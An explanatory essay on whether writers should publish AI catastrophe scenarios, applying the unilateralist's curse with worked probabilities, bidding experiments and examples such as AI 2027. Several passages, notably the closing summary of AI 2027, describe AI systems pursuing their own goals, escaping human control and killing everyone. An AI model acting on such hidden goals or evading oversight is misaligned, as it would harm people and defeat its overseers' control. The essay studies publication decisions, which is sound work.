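# The unilateralist's curse and the decision to publish AI catastrophe scenarios

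## AI catastrophe scenarios and who decides to publish them

An AI catastrophe scenario is a detailed story of how artificial intelligence could lead to disaster. In some, AI systems take over in pursuit of goals their makers never intended. In others, the economy collapses because software has replaced so many office workers. Many people write these scenarios, and each can publish without asking the others.

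Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, described what happens when each of many well-meaning people can carry out some act on their own judgment. Their judgments will differ, and the person who thinks best of the act will go ahead even if everyone else would rather not. Over many such cases, harmful acts happen more often than they should. They call this bias the unilateralist's curse. If it applies to AI catastrophe scenarios, writers have a reason for caution even when they feel sure that publishing would do good.

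### What counts as a scenario

For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works for accounts of "loss of control", roughly a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Many people warn that AI could be disastrous without saying how, so the team counted a passage as a scenario only if it gave causal detail. This could be a detailed narrative of the events leading to the outcome or an abstract but highly detailed argument about how an AI system could bring it about. The team found 40 scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its economic cost, and four of those ended in human extinction.

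Here, an AI catastrophe scenario means a narrative of a disaster involving AI, including economic disasters in which nobody loses control of an AI system. The wider genre includes milder futures. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications.

A forecast puts a date or a probability on an event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would match or beat people across human work by 2047. A scenario strings many events together, and each added event makes the whole less likely. If a story has twenty steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the ones before, the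 full story has only about a 12 percent chance of coming true. So a scenario can be worth reading even though its details are almost certainly wrong. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without first agreeing on the odds.

Some works are both scenarios and forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that his group's *AI 2027* was a "scenario forecast". At each point in the story, the authors wrote what they thought was most likely to happen next. He contrasted it with the group's later *AI 2040: Plan A*, which has the same year-by-year form but is a recommendation and assumes that the government follows it.

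A scenario differs from a novel mostly in how the author works. In his earlier scenario *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) observed that most stories are written backwards, with events arranged to reach an ending the author already has in mind. He tried to work forwards, writing a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took 2022 as given, and so on. The result can still look a lot like fiction. A column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), called *AI 2027* "rigorously researched science fiction".

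Technical threat analysis also traces the steps from cause to harm, but it does not need characters, dates or a plot. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, and compares them along seven dimensions such as intent and reach. It then maps how an initial hazard leads to harm, so that specialists can look for places to intervene. A scenario writer may start from the same causal chain and turn it into a story that a general reader will finish.

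### Who publishes them

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021 for a workshop, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an AI safety nonprofit. He decided which parts to publish, posting the years 2022 to 2026 and holding back an unfinished draft of 2027, in which AI takes over. He later explained that he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to post the rest first. He never finished the draft.

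*AI 2027* followed in April 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, four people wrote its content and hundreds gave feedback on the text before release, but nothing on the page suggests that any of the reviewers had a veto. The group also offered $2,500 to anyone who could write a high-quality alternative scenario, and it named three existing scenarios by other writers that would have met its standard, including *AI and Leviathan* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*.

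*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, sorted by who, if anyone, meant to kill. Critch works on AI at Berkeley and Tsimerman is a mathematician in Toronto. They wanted to answer the "But how?" that people ask in policy debates when someone mentions extinction. They also thought that many people privately find such outcomes plausible but feel odd being the one to raise them, and that a public text might change this. They knew that predictions can be self-fulfilling, and wrote that they did not want to detract from hopeful ones.

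Citrini Research, which publishes a widely read investment newsletter, posted an essay on 22 February 2026 about a "global intelligence crisis". In its scenario, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers, formerly high-earning borrowers default on their mortgages, unemployment passes 10 percent and the stock market falls 38 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) covered the essay for *Fortune* in *The week the AI scare turned real* and spoke to Laks Ganapathi, founder of another investment research firm, Unicus, who said her firm had produced a very similar note in mid-January. If she is right, two firms developed much the same scenario within about six weeks, and the idea would have existed even if Citrini had not published its essay.

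Writers have continued to publish such scenarios. In July 2026 a writer published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on several kinds of bad outcome, and stated that the opinions were not those of OpenAI or Harvard. The outcomes include catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power in a few human hands, and a "hot mess" with no single cause, which the writer thinks is the most likely way for things to go badly. In September 2026 Axios published an account for general readers, *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

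None of these authors needed permission from any of the others. Employers are a partial exception. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, recalls in *Introducing AI 2027* that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the 2021 scenario, and that while he worked there he was limited in what he could speculate about in public. But such a limit applies only to the employee, so anyone else with a similar idea is still free to publish it.

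### One willing publisher is enough

Bostrom and colleagues give an everyday example of the problem. A sports team is planning a surprise birthday party for its coach. One player decides that it would be more fun to tell the coach in advance and lets word slip, although the other players disagree. This spoils the surprise, even though the player has no malice and wants the party to go well.

Newsrooms regularly face the same problem, with more at stake. Several outlets may know the name of a murder suspect whom prosecutors have not yet charged, when publishing it could bias the trial. They may learn that a celebrity has died by suicide, when reporting it could prompt copycats, or they may hold leaked government documents that bear on national security. Each outlet weighs the public interest against the risk. If one outlet in ten publishes, the other nine have achieved very little by holding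 back. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that information is more likely to be published when more journalists have access to it.

An *initiative* is an act that any one of several people can carry out alone. Here, the act is making a particular scenario or idea public. Its *true value*, which Bostrom and colleagues write as V*, is its actual net effect on the common good. For a scenario, V* is the good it does, perhaps by prompting precautions, minus the harm, perhaps from giving a malicious reader a plan. Nobody knows V* exactly, so each possible publisher has only an *estimate* of it. The *error* is the difference between that estimate and V*.

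The curse can arise even if V*, the true value of publishing, is positive for most scenarios. When a scenario would do more good than harm, the public benefits if one person is willing to publish it despite many others' doubts. Harm results when V* is negative and one person overestimates it enough to think it positive. Such an error becomes more likely as the number of possible publishers grows.

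An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from spreading true information. The term comes from a 2011 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom and colleagues mention it only in passing in their paper on the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that people who disagree about an initiative might share their data and reasoning, but note that disclosing information is sometimes the act in dispute.

The term only partly fits scenarios, though this is an inference, not a point Bostrom and colleagues make. A scenario is invented, so any "true information" must be something it contains, such as a workable method of attack or a real weakness in a defence. Other harms don't depend on truth, since a story about mass unemployment can frighten investors even if its economics are wrong. The unilateralist's curse covers both kinds of harm because V* includes every effect of publication.

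### Whether, how much and how widely

People who argue about publishing scenarios often fail to distinguish between whether to publish, how much detail to give, and how widely to promote the result. An objection to one of these may not apply to the others.

Scenario writers have mostly wanted more detail. Kokotajlo admired the AI researcher Paul Christiano's earlier "tales of doom" but regretted that they gave no dates, durations or numbers. The AI Futures Project opens *AI 2027* by complaining that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and it tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". But a scenario can describe what happens in detail without explaining how to do it. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a robotics company caught up in a war with governments releases lethal pathogens from drones. They mention only that the company relied on public information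 and robot-built laboratory equipment, so a reader can follow how most of humanity dies without learning anything about making a pathogen. Growth rates and dates can likewise be added to a scenario without making it more useful to a criminal.

Promotion varies just as much. The AI Futures Project had a dedicated website for *AI 2027*, and Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging," Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in the column that The Star carried. *Jacob Watts shortform*, a brief post on the online forum LessWrong, instead proposes that authors release scenarios only as a zip file or in a simple cipher. The post warns that because AI companies train their models on text from the internet, stories about chatbots that turn murderous might make such behaviour more likely in later models. It therefore calls open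 publication "likely net negative", though it grants that the stories are worth thinking about.

This section is mainly about the decision to publish a scenario at all. After publishing, an author can still add detail or stop promoting the scenario, but cannot take it back. Anyone who has read it can also retell it with more detail or to a larger audience, so the author's restraint about detail and promotion is effective only as long as other people share it.

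### What others have written on the question

Three web searches found no work that applies the unilateralist's curse to publishing AI catastrophe scenarios, but the search was small and such work may exist.

The nearest discussions are short exchanges on LessWrong. *How not to write the cookbook of doom*, by someone planning research on dangerous AI capabilities, asks how to communicate about AI risk in a way that does more good than harm, since describing the steps in a takeover might give a malicious or careless reader ideas. The respondent answers that the only way is to show the material to a small group of vetted people, but wonders who has both the ethical maturity and the power to do the right thing with it. Both writers consider what readers might do with the material, but not how many other people could publish the same steps.

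A commenter under *Informational hazards and the cost effectiveness of open* worries that public discussion of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, may advertise it as a tool for global domination, but doubts that silence would have been better, because few people would then have worked on making AI safe. LessWrong's *Information hazards* page lists related posts, including Vanessa Kosoy's call for an AI infohazard policy (2020) and the AI company Conjecture's internal policy (2022).

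The argument therefore has to draw on general sources. The model comes from Bostrom and colleagues, whose examples range from the hydrogen bomb to the release of rabbits in Australia but include no AI scenarios. The facts about scenarios come mostly from people who were not thinking about the curse. Where the argument connects the model to these facts without naming a source for the connection, the connection is an inference, not a published claim.

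## The model: why the most favorable judge decides

Bostrom and colleagues put the curse into a simple mathematical model, which gives the chance that somebody will publish a harmful scenario.

### From one judge to many

There are N possible publishers. Each person's estimate is the true value V* plus an error, d, which may be positive or negative. In the model, the errors are independent, so knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's. In practice, people who rely on the same sources tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the effect. Each person publishes if their estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues call people who follow this rule naive.

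Let F(x) be the chance that an error is no larger than x. A person stays silent when V* + d is zero or less, which means that d is no larger than −V*. The chance of this is F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all N people stay silent is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. Someone publishes in all other cases:

P(someone publishes) = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In a worked example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of errors then lie between −1 and +1, so one unit of value is roughly the size of a typical misjudgment. If a scenario has V* = −1, publishing it would do one unit of net harm. A person deciding alone would publish it only if their error exceeded +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that someone publishes is 29 percent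 with two people, 50 percent with four, 58 percent with five, 82 percent with ten and 97 percent with twenty. Each person in the group of twenty still has an 84 percent chance of judging the scenario correctly, the same as the person deciding alone.

The chance of publication also depends on how harmful the scenario is. With five people, someone publishes 84 percent of the time if V* is −0.5 but only 11 percent of the time if V* is −2, because few people underestimate the harm by that much. The expected loss is the harm multiplied by the chance of publication. For five people, it is greatest when V* is close to −1, where the harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it. Slightly harmful scenarios are published almost every time but do little damage, and terrible ones are rarely published.

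The danger zone widens when people judge less accurately. Doubling the size of their errors raises the chance that at least one of four people publishes the V* = −1 scenario from 50 to 77 percent.

As N grows, the chance that someone publishes a harmful scenario approaches certainty. This is because the chance that nobody publishes is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, which approaches 0 when F(−V*) is below 1. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note one exception in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier working paper. If errors have a maximum size and the harm is greater than that maximum, F(−V*) equals 1 and nobody publishes, however many people have the chance. This may be true of some scenarios, such as one containing a complete recipe for a weapon, if everyone able to write it could see that publishing it was wrong.

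Good scenarios, by contrast, almost always come out. If V* is +1 and five people could publish, all five must underestimate the scenario for the public to miss it, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. (Where any one person can block an act, a single pessimist is enough to stop it.)

### Well-meaning people with unbiased judgment

Everyone in the model means well, and the curse still arises. Selfish publishers would add another source of harm, because they may gain from publishing something that hurts everyone else.

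No one in the model is biased towards publishing. People are as likely to overestimate the true value as to underestimate it, so their estimates are right on average. The group is biased, however, because its decision follows the highest estimate. If people tended to be optimistic, harmful publications would be more common, but a single optimist is enough to cause one. General pessimism might offset the curse while the group is small, but the chance of a harmful publication keeps growing with N as long as some people can still overestimate by enough.

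Economists already knew the same pattern from auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) suggests demonstrating it in a classroom by filling a jar with coins, noting the total and auctioning the jar to the students. The average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid will be above it. The students are all guessing the same sum, and whoever guesses highest wins and overpays. Publishers in the model want to help everyone rather than get a bargain, but the outcome still depends on the most favorable estimate, as it does in an auction.

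Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, explains why groups often judge better than individuals. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any one juror, and with enough jurors it is almost certain to be right. Averaging works in a similar way. If five people averaged their estimates of the V* = −1 scenario, the average would be above zero only about 1 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for one person's estimate. Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the true value, while its highest estimate tends to move further above it. With standard normal errors, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.2 above the true value, the highest of ten 1.5 above, and the highest of a hundred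 2.5 above. Five people who would judge very well as a jury can therefore still be dangerous if each can publish independently.

### Reasoning from the decisive case

Bidders who understand the winner's curse protect themselves by bidding less than their own estimate of the prize, which economists call bid shading. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, a short reply to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong (2016) applies the same idea to unilateral action, advising that when many people could start a project alone, each should lower their estimate of its benefit.

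To work out how much to lower their estimate of the value of publishing, a writer can start by asking when their choice matters. If somebody else will publish the scenario anyway, staying silent changes nothing. The writer's choice settles the outcome only when everyone else who considered the scenario has judged against publishing it. The writer should therefore estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that all the others have decided against it, and publish only if that value is still positive.

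A writer who reasons like this doesn't need to know what the others think. They assume that none of the others will publish, because their own decision has an effect only if that is true.

Bostrom and colleagues express the step with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) · P(V*) / P(win)

Here "win" means being the person who decides, P(V*) is what the writer believed about the value of such scenarios beforehand, and P(V* | win) is what they should believe given that they are the one who decides. In the working paper's example, the formula for P(win | V*) averages over every estimate the writer might have formed. Each of the N people is equally likely to hold the highest estimate, whatever V* is, so that average is always 1/N and the writer would learn nothing from it. To learn something, the writer has to use the estimate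 they actually hold.

### Deriving the threshold

Before judging a particular scenario, a writer has some idea of what scenarios in general are worth, which statisticians call a prior. Suppose that the true values of scenarios also follow a standard normal distribution, so half would do good, half would do harm, and most are within one unit of zero. A writer with this prior shouldn't take an estimate at face value, because an estimate of +1 could come from a good scenario or from an overestimate of a mediocre one. With these numbers, the two explanations deserve equal weight, so a person who has only their own estimate x should expect the true value to be x/2.

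A person who alone can publish should therefore do so whenever x is above zero. When more people can publish, each should do so only if their estimate exceeds a higher *threshold*, T. The best T is the one that gives the highest expected value when everybody uses it.

Suppose there are two people, and the first has an estimate of exactly T. If T is the best threshold, this person must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If publishing had positive expected value at T, both people would do better with a slightly lower threshold, and if it had negative expected value, they would do better with a slightly higher one. The first person's choice matters only when the other stays silent, so the expected value of publishing must be zero given that one estimate equals T and the other is below T.

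With two estimates, x₁ and x₂, the expected true value is (x₁ + x₂)/3. The divisor is three because the prior counts as a third estimate, whose value is zero. So the condition holds when T plus the average of the other person's estimate, given that it is below T, is zero.

To find that average, start with what the first person can predict about the second. Knowing only that their own estimate is T, they should expect the other estimate to be around T/2. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is 3/2: 1/2 for the remaining doubt about V* and 1 for the other person's error. The part of this bell curve that lies below T has an average of

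T/2 − √(3/2) · φ(T/√6) / Φ(T/√6)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. Adding T, setting the total to zero and rearranging gives

T · Φ(T/√6) = √(2/3) · φ(T/√6)

At T = 0.54, both sides are about 0.32, so 0.54 is the threshold for two people. The silent person's estimate then averages −0.54, which cancels the first person's +0.54.

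For larger groups the condition is the same, with N − 1 silent people in place of one. The threshold rises to about 0.8 for three people, 1 for four and 1.1 for five. Bostrom and colleagues give the figures for two and four people, which they find by searching for the T that maximizes the average of V* multiplied by the chance that somebody's estimate exceeds T. Setting the slope of that average to zero gives the condition derived here.

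### What a threshold of 1 means

Taken alone, an estimate of +1 gives publication an expected value of +0.5 and a 76 percent chance of doing more good than harm. A lone writer could publish at any chance above 50 percent, but one of four writers who could each publish should wait until their own evidence puts the chance at 76 percent. Even then, publishing just breaks even, because the writer's choice matters only if the other three have considered the same idea and decided against publishing it.

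The table gives the chance that at least one of four people publishes a scenario, first if each publishes whenever their estimate is above 0, and then if each publishes only if it is above 1.

| True value V* | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9% | 0.5% |
| −1 | 50% | 9% |
| −0.5 | 77% | 24% |
| +0.5 | 99% | 77% |
| +1 | over 99% | 94% |
| +2 | over 99% | over 99% |

The higher threshold prevents most harmful publications and very few of the most valuable ones. But when a scenario would do a modest amount of good (V* = +0.5), the higher threshold raises the chance that nobody publishes it from 1 percent to 23 percent.

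A lone writer who follows their own estimate gains an average of 0.28 units per scenario across the prior. Four naive writers gain only 0.23 as a group, so adding judges makes the result worse. Four writers who each use a threshold of 1 gain 0.33, which is more than the lone writer gains, even though they never speak to each other. Somebody who always knew V* would gain 0.40.

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If most scenarios of some kind do good, the prior should start above zero and the threshold should be lower. A writer also has to guess N, the number of people who could publish. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, and also that real people start from different priors and share some of their information. They doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, partly because the value of a real decision can rarely be reduced to a single number. A scenario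 writer can still use the direction of the result and its rough size. The threshold rises fastest at first, and going from one possible publisher to four raises it by as much as a typical error.

### When the others reason in the same way

In the argument from the decisive case, a writer infers from the others' silence that they thought badly of the scenario. But their silence is weaker evidence if they are also holding back because of the curse, since some of them may have thought well of the scenario.

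A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, follows this thought to its end in a simpler game. Scientists have made a dangerous discovery and each can write the paper that reveals it. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each scientist has a private impression that is right with probability p. Suppose that all of them write whenever their impression is favorable. A scientist with a favorable impression who imagines being decisive must conclude that all n − 1 others had unfavorable ones. The chance that the paper is good is then

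1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2))

Suppose there are three scientists with independent impressions that are right 75 percent of the time, and going ahead is initially as likely to be good as bad. If one scientist has a favorable impression and takes the other two's silence as a sign that theirs are unfavorable, the chance that going ahead is good is 25 percent, so the scientist should stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think. Silence then carries no information, so a scientist with a favorable impression should go ahead after all, and the argument starts again.

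The loop ends when each scientist with a favorable impression writes the paper only some of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. If there are 15 scientists and their impressions are right 75 percent of the time, each one with a favorable impression should write the paper about 15 percent of the time. A bad paper then appears about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if they all followed their impressions, and a good paper fails to appear about 18 percent of the time. The post calls these results "rather lousy" and recommends that the scientists cooperate, for instance by voting.

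The scientists need to randomize because their impressions are only favorable or unfavorable. People who can tell a strong case from a weak one can use a threshold instead, which resolves the circularity without randomizing. For two people, a threshold of 0.54 already accounts for each other's caution. If the second person were naive and published on any estimate above zero, that person's silence would be stronger evidence against publishing, and the first should wait for an estimate of about 0.84. A writer who believes the others are very cautious can therefore set a lower threshold than one who believes they are eager to publish.

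Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved a general version of this. He considered people who share the same goals, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and cannot communicate. If they all adopt the best shared strategy, no one can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone. So a well-meaning writer who trusts the others to use the threshold has no reason to depart from it. The proof covers only strategies that everyone shares, and Armstrong thinks it plausible that a group could do better by giving its members different roles.

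### The principle of conformity

Thresholds are one way to follow a more general rule, which Bostrom and colleagues call the *principle of conformity*. It applies when each member of a group acting for the common good can carry out or block an initiative regardless of the others. Each member should become less likely to do either alone, by just enough that, if everyone did the same, the curse would not be expected to produce too many or too few initiatives.

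Writers who follow the principle can keep their own opinion of a scenario and should still publish when the case is strong enough. This is less than the conformity with the majority that the name suggests. The example with four people shows what "just enough" means. Half of all scenarios in the prior would do good, but a group of four naive writers would publish 80 percent. With a threshold of 1, each writer alone would publish only about 24 percent, but the group would publish very close to half.

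Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply. People can share their information and reasoning before they decide, adjust their own estimates as in the threshold calculation, or keep their estimates but defer to the group in how they act, through a vote or an existing institution. Only adjusting one's own estimate always works without contact between the people involved, so it is useful to a writer who doesn't know who else has had the same idea.

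How much the principle matters depends on what happens after someone acts. The model treats the act as final. Bostrom and colleagues expect a milder form of the curse where people can reverse a decision, because undoing mistakes still wastes effort and some harm may occur before anyone notices. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because drug development has many later stages designed to catch dangerous compounds. He thinks the curse deserves most attention where society has no such protections, and he names future AI as an example. He means the technology itself, but the same test applies to writing about it. A writer who posts a draft directly to the internet skips the later check that a critical editor would provide.

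### Whether people make the correction unaided

Writers would need no advice about the curse if people naturally allowed for the case in which their own decision settles the outcome. Economists have studied the same reasoning in laboratories since the 1980s, mostly by asking people to bid for something of uncertain value.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment that the economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994. Each subject made a single bid for a company. The company was worth some amount v to its owner and one and a half times as much to the subject, so a sale always created value. The owner, played by a computer, knew v and sold whenever the bid was at least v. The subject knew only that v was equally likely to be any value in a given range.

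In one version, v lay between 1.50 and 6.00 and averaged 3.75, so the company was worth 5.63 to the subject on average. A successful bid of 3.78 earns an average profit of only 0.18, not the 1.85 implied by that average, because the owner accepts only when v is below 3.78. Companies in that range have an average v of 2.64 and are worth 3.96 to the subject on average. A bid of 3.00 succeeds less often but earns more overall. As with publishing, the subject should estimate the value of the prize on the assumption that the bid succeeds.

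Holt and Sherman ran two more versions. In one, the range was so narrow that a person who ignored this question would bid too little, and in the other, the naive bid and the best bid were the same.

| Version | Range of v | Best bid | Naive bid | Mean actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| Loser's curse | 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| No curse | 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

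The subjects bid too much where naive reasoning leads to high bids, too little where it leads to low ones, and about the right amount where it does no harm. This is what we would expect if they worked out what the company was worth on average but forgot to ask what they would learn from a successful bid. The pattern is hard to explain by a love of winning or a general lack of caution, since either should push bids in the same direction each time. A subject who bid exactly the mean would have earned about 27 percent less than the best possible amount in both the winner's curse and the loser's curse versions.

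This was a takeover bid, with one buyer and one seller, but true auctions give similar results. In *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, Holt and Sherman (2014) had two people bid against each other for a prize whose value had two independent parts, and each bidder saw one part. The subjects suffered the winner's curse, and the naive model matched their bids better than any other model the researchers considered.

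Cohen and Li summarize research in which the winner's curse persisted despite high stakes and moderate practice, and faded only among bidders with a great deal of experience. In a 1989 study, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their job, did no better in the laboratory than students. They had probably learned rules of thumb that worked in their trade and did not think to apply them elsewhere.

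Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, looked for the step where people go wrong. They used a vote, which is closer to the publishing case because one person's choice matters only if the others' choices leave the outcome open. A computer picked one ball at random from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The subject knew how many balls of each color the jar held but did not see the chosen one. The subject then voted for a color along with two computer players that had seen the ball, and won $2 if the majority named the right color. The subject also knew how the computer players voted. If the ball was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a stated probability and red otherwise.

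The subject's vote can change the result only if the two computer players disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. So the subject should always vote blue, even when nine of the ten balls are red, and needs no calculation to see this. Yet 79 percent of subjects who got no feedback still failed to vote this way after several rounds, as did 50 percent of those who got detailed feedback after every round.

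Esponda and Vespa then let a new group of subjects see the computer players' votes before casting their own. Only 22 percent of this group failed to draw the right conclusion from a split vote. When the researchers gave the successful subjects the original task, in which they had to imagine the split, 79 percent failed. These subjects could learn from other players' choices when they saw them, but most had trouble when they had to imagine them.

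A scenario writer is nearly always in the harder position, because people who think of a scenario and decide against publishing it rarely say so. The writer usually has to imagine those decisions without seeing them.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2000 study of mock juries, in which individuals voted as if their own vote would be decisive, and a 2003 study of federal auctions, in which firms' bids were impressively rational. The auction result fits the finding that long experience helps, because such firms are specialists who bid repeatedly and lose money when they are wrong. The jury result is weaker than it looks. When a conviction had to be unanimous, jurors with evidence of innocence sometimes voted to convict, as the theory predicts, but Esponda and Vespa point out that a juror might do this simply to avoid being the one person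 who lets the defendant go free.

### From bidding to publishing

None of these experiments involved publishing, and in all of them the subjects could earn money for themselves. Applying their results to well-meaning writers is therefore an inference, stronger on some points than on others.

The winner's curse does not seem to require greed or rivalry. Cohen and Li describe a 2009 experiment by Gary Charness and Dan Levin in which subjects bid for a company with no other player involved, turning over a card that took the place of the owner. They still bid too much. When the researchers presented a simple version of the task as an open choice between lotteries, so that subjects did not have to work out what a successful bid would mean, most of the overbidding disappeared. Someone who wants to help the world has to work this out just as much as someone who wants to make a profit.

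Writers also have fewer chances to learn. A bidder who overpays soon finds out by how much, but a writer seldom finds out whether publishing a scenario did more good than harm. The effects are spread over many readers and years, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If bidders need long practice with clear feedback to overcome the winner's curse, writers, who get almost no feedback, will probably have more trouble overcoming the unilateralist's curse.

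The experiments are a poor guide to how large the mistake would be. Subjects knew the range of possible values and the rules the other players followed, while a scenario writer has to guess at both. Concern for others might also change behavior in ways that bidding experiments cannot show. Some people are more careful about harming strangers than about losing their own money, and they may already hold back more than the threshold requires. Others feel a duty to warn the public, which could make them more willing to publish than bidders are to bid.

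## What publishing a scenario can do, and how far judgments of it differ

The curse grows with the spread of people's estimates, so it is most serious for acts whose effects are hard to judge, such as publishing an AI catastrophe scenario.

To estimate V*, a writer has to guess who will read the scenario, what they will come to believe, what they will do about it and whether that will help. The writer then has to compare the result with what would happen without the scenario.

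The estimate is especially unreliable when the good and the harm are both large. Suppose a scenario would do five units of good and six of harm, so V* is −1. A writer who judges the good correctly but underestimates the harm by a fifth will put V* at +0.2 and publish. A writer's errors about the good and the harm also combine. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the error in V* has a standard deviation of about 1.4. With five possible publishers, the chance that at least one publishes this scenario is then 75 percent, compared with 58 percent if the error in V* has a standard deviation of 1.

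Someone who misjudges the size of the audience may get the magnitude of V* wrong but not its sign, because ten times as many readers may mean ten times the good and ten times the harm. Some effects, though, appear only with a large audience. An essay about a future recession will not move share prices if a few hundred people read it, but it might if millions do.

### What writers hope to achieve

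Critics can test detailed claims. After *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project invited skeptics to bet against it. The skeptic Jan Kulveit staked $800 against $100 that it would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Another critic, Peter Johnson, objected that the group's forecast of AI progress assumed such steep acceleration that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to human-level AI within a few years. The group replied that the trend was never meant for such a starting point, but admitted that it had built this part of the forecast in a "quick-and-dirty" way and promised to make its influence clearer.

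A scenario with numerical estimates allows arguments that a warning without numbers would not. For example, Steve Newman questioned the group's estimate that AI could speed up AI research about 250-fold. Such a speedup requires almost every part of the work to become faster, because if even 1 percent of it continues at the old pace, the whole can go at most 100 times as fast. The group endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AI systems better than the best human researchers would leave no tasks at the old pace, although a shortage of computing power could still limit them.

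Writers also hope to reach people in power. Within weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, members of the group had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance soon said he had read the scenario.

A third hope is that readers will prepare. This benefit is the hardest to document because people who take precautions rarely record why. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, offers some support for it in Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). He considers it helpful and necessary to think through the risks of a new shock like AI, though he expects AI to be much like earlier shocks.

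### What critics fear

A scenario may encourage the race it warns about. If officials read that AI could give one country a decisive lead, they may decide to move faster. *AI 2027* can be accused of this because China does not pause in either ending, so an American reader could conclude that it would be too risky for the United States to pause.

A vivid story can also make its outcome look settled, leaving readers with less reason to try to prevent it. Election forecasts raise the same worry. Some people have suggested that confident predictions of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 kept some of her supporters at home, but the claim is hard to check because few people would admit to staying home for that reason.

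Economic scenarios can frighten investors, and the damage may spread beyond shareholders. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10 percent fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would reduce US economic growth by about half a percentage point (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *People are getting fake news on their phones*).

Finally, AI models trained on stories about hostile AI may learn to imitate it. This is plausible, but one scenario adds very little to the decades of science fiction already in the training data. A popular scenario probably adds more through the articles and arguments it provokes than through its own text.

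Some of these harms and gains come from the same features. Dates and numbers let critics check a scenario, but they also make it look more certain than it is. A writer who removes them to avoid this harm may also make the scenario harder to check.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents do more and more of its research. China steals one of its models. Late in 2027, staff find evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, has goals of its own, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee votes to keep racing, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes to slow down, and people keep control and go on to settle the solar system.

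Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with two of the authors.

Vance spoke about the scenario on the podcast of *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

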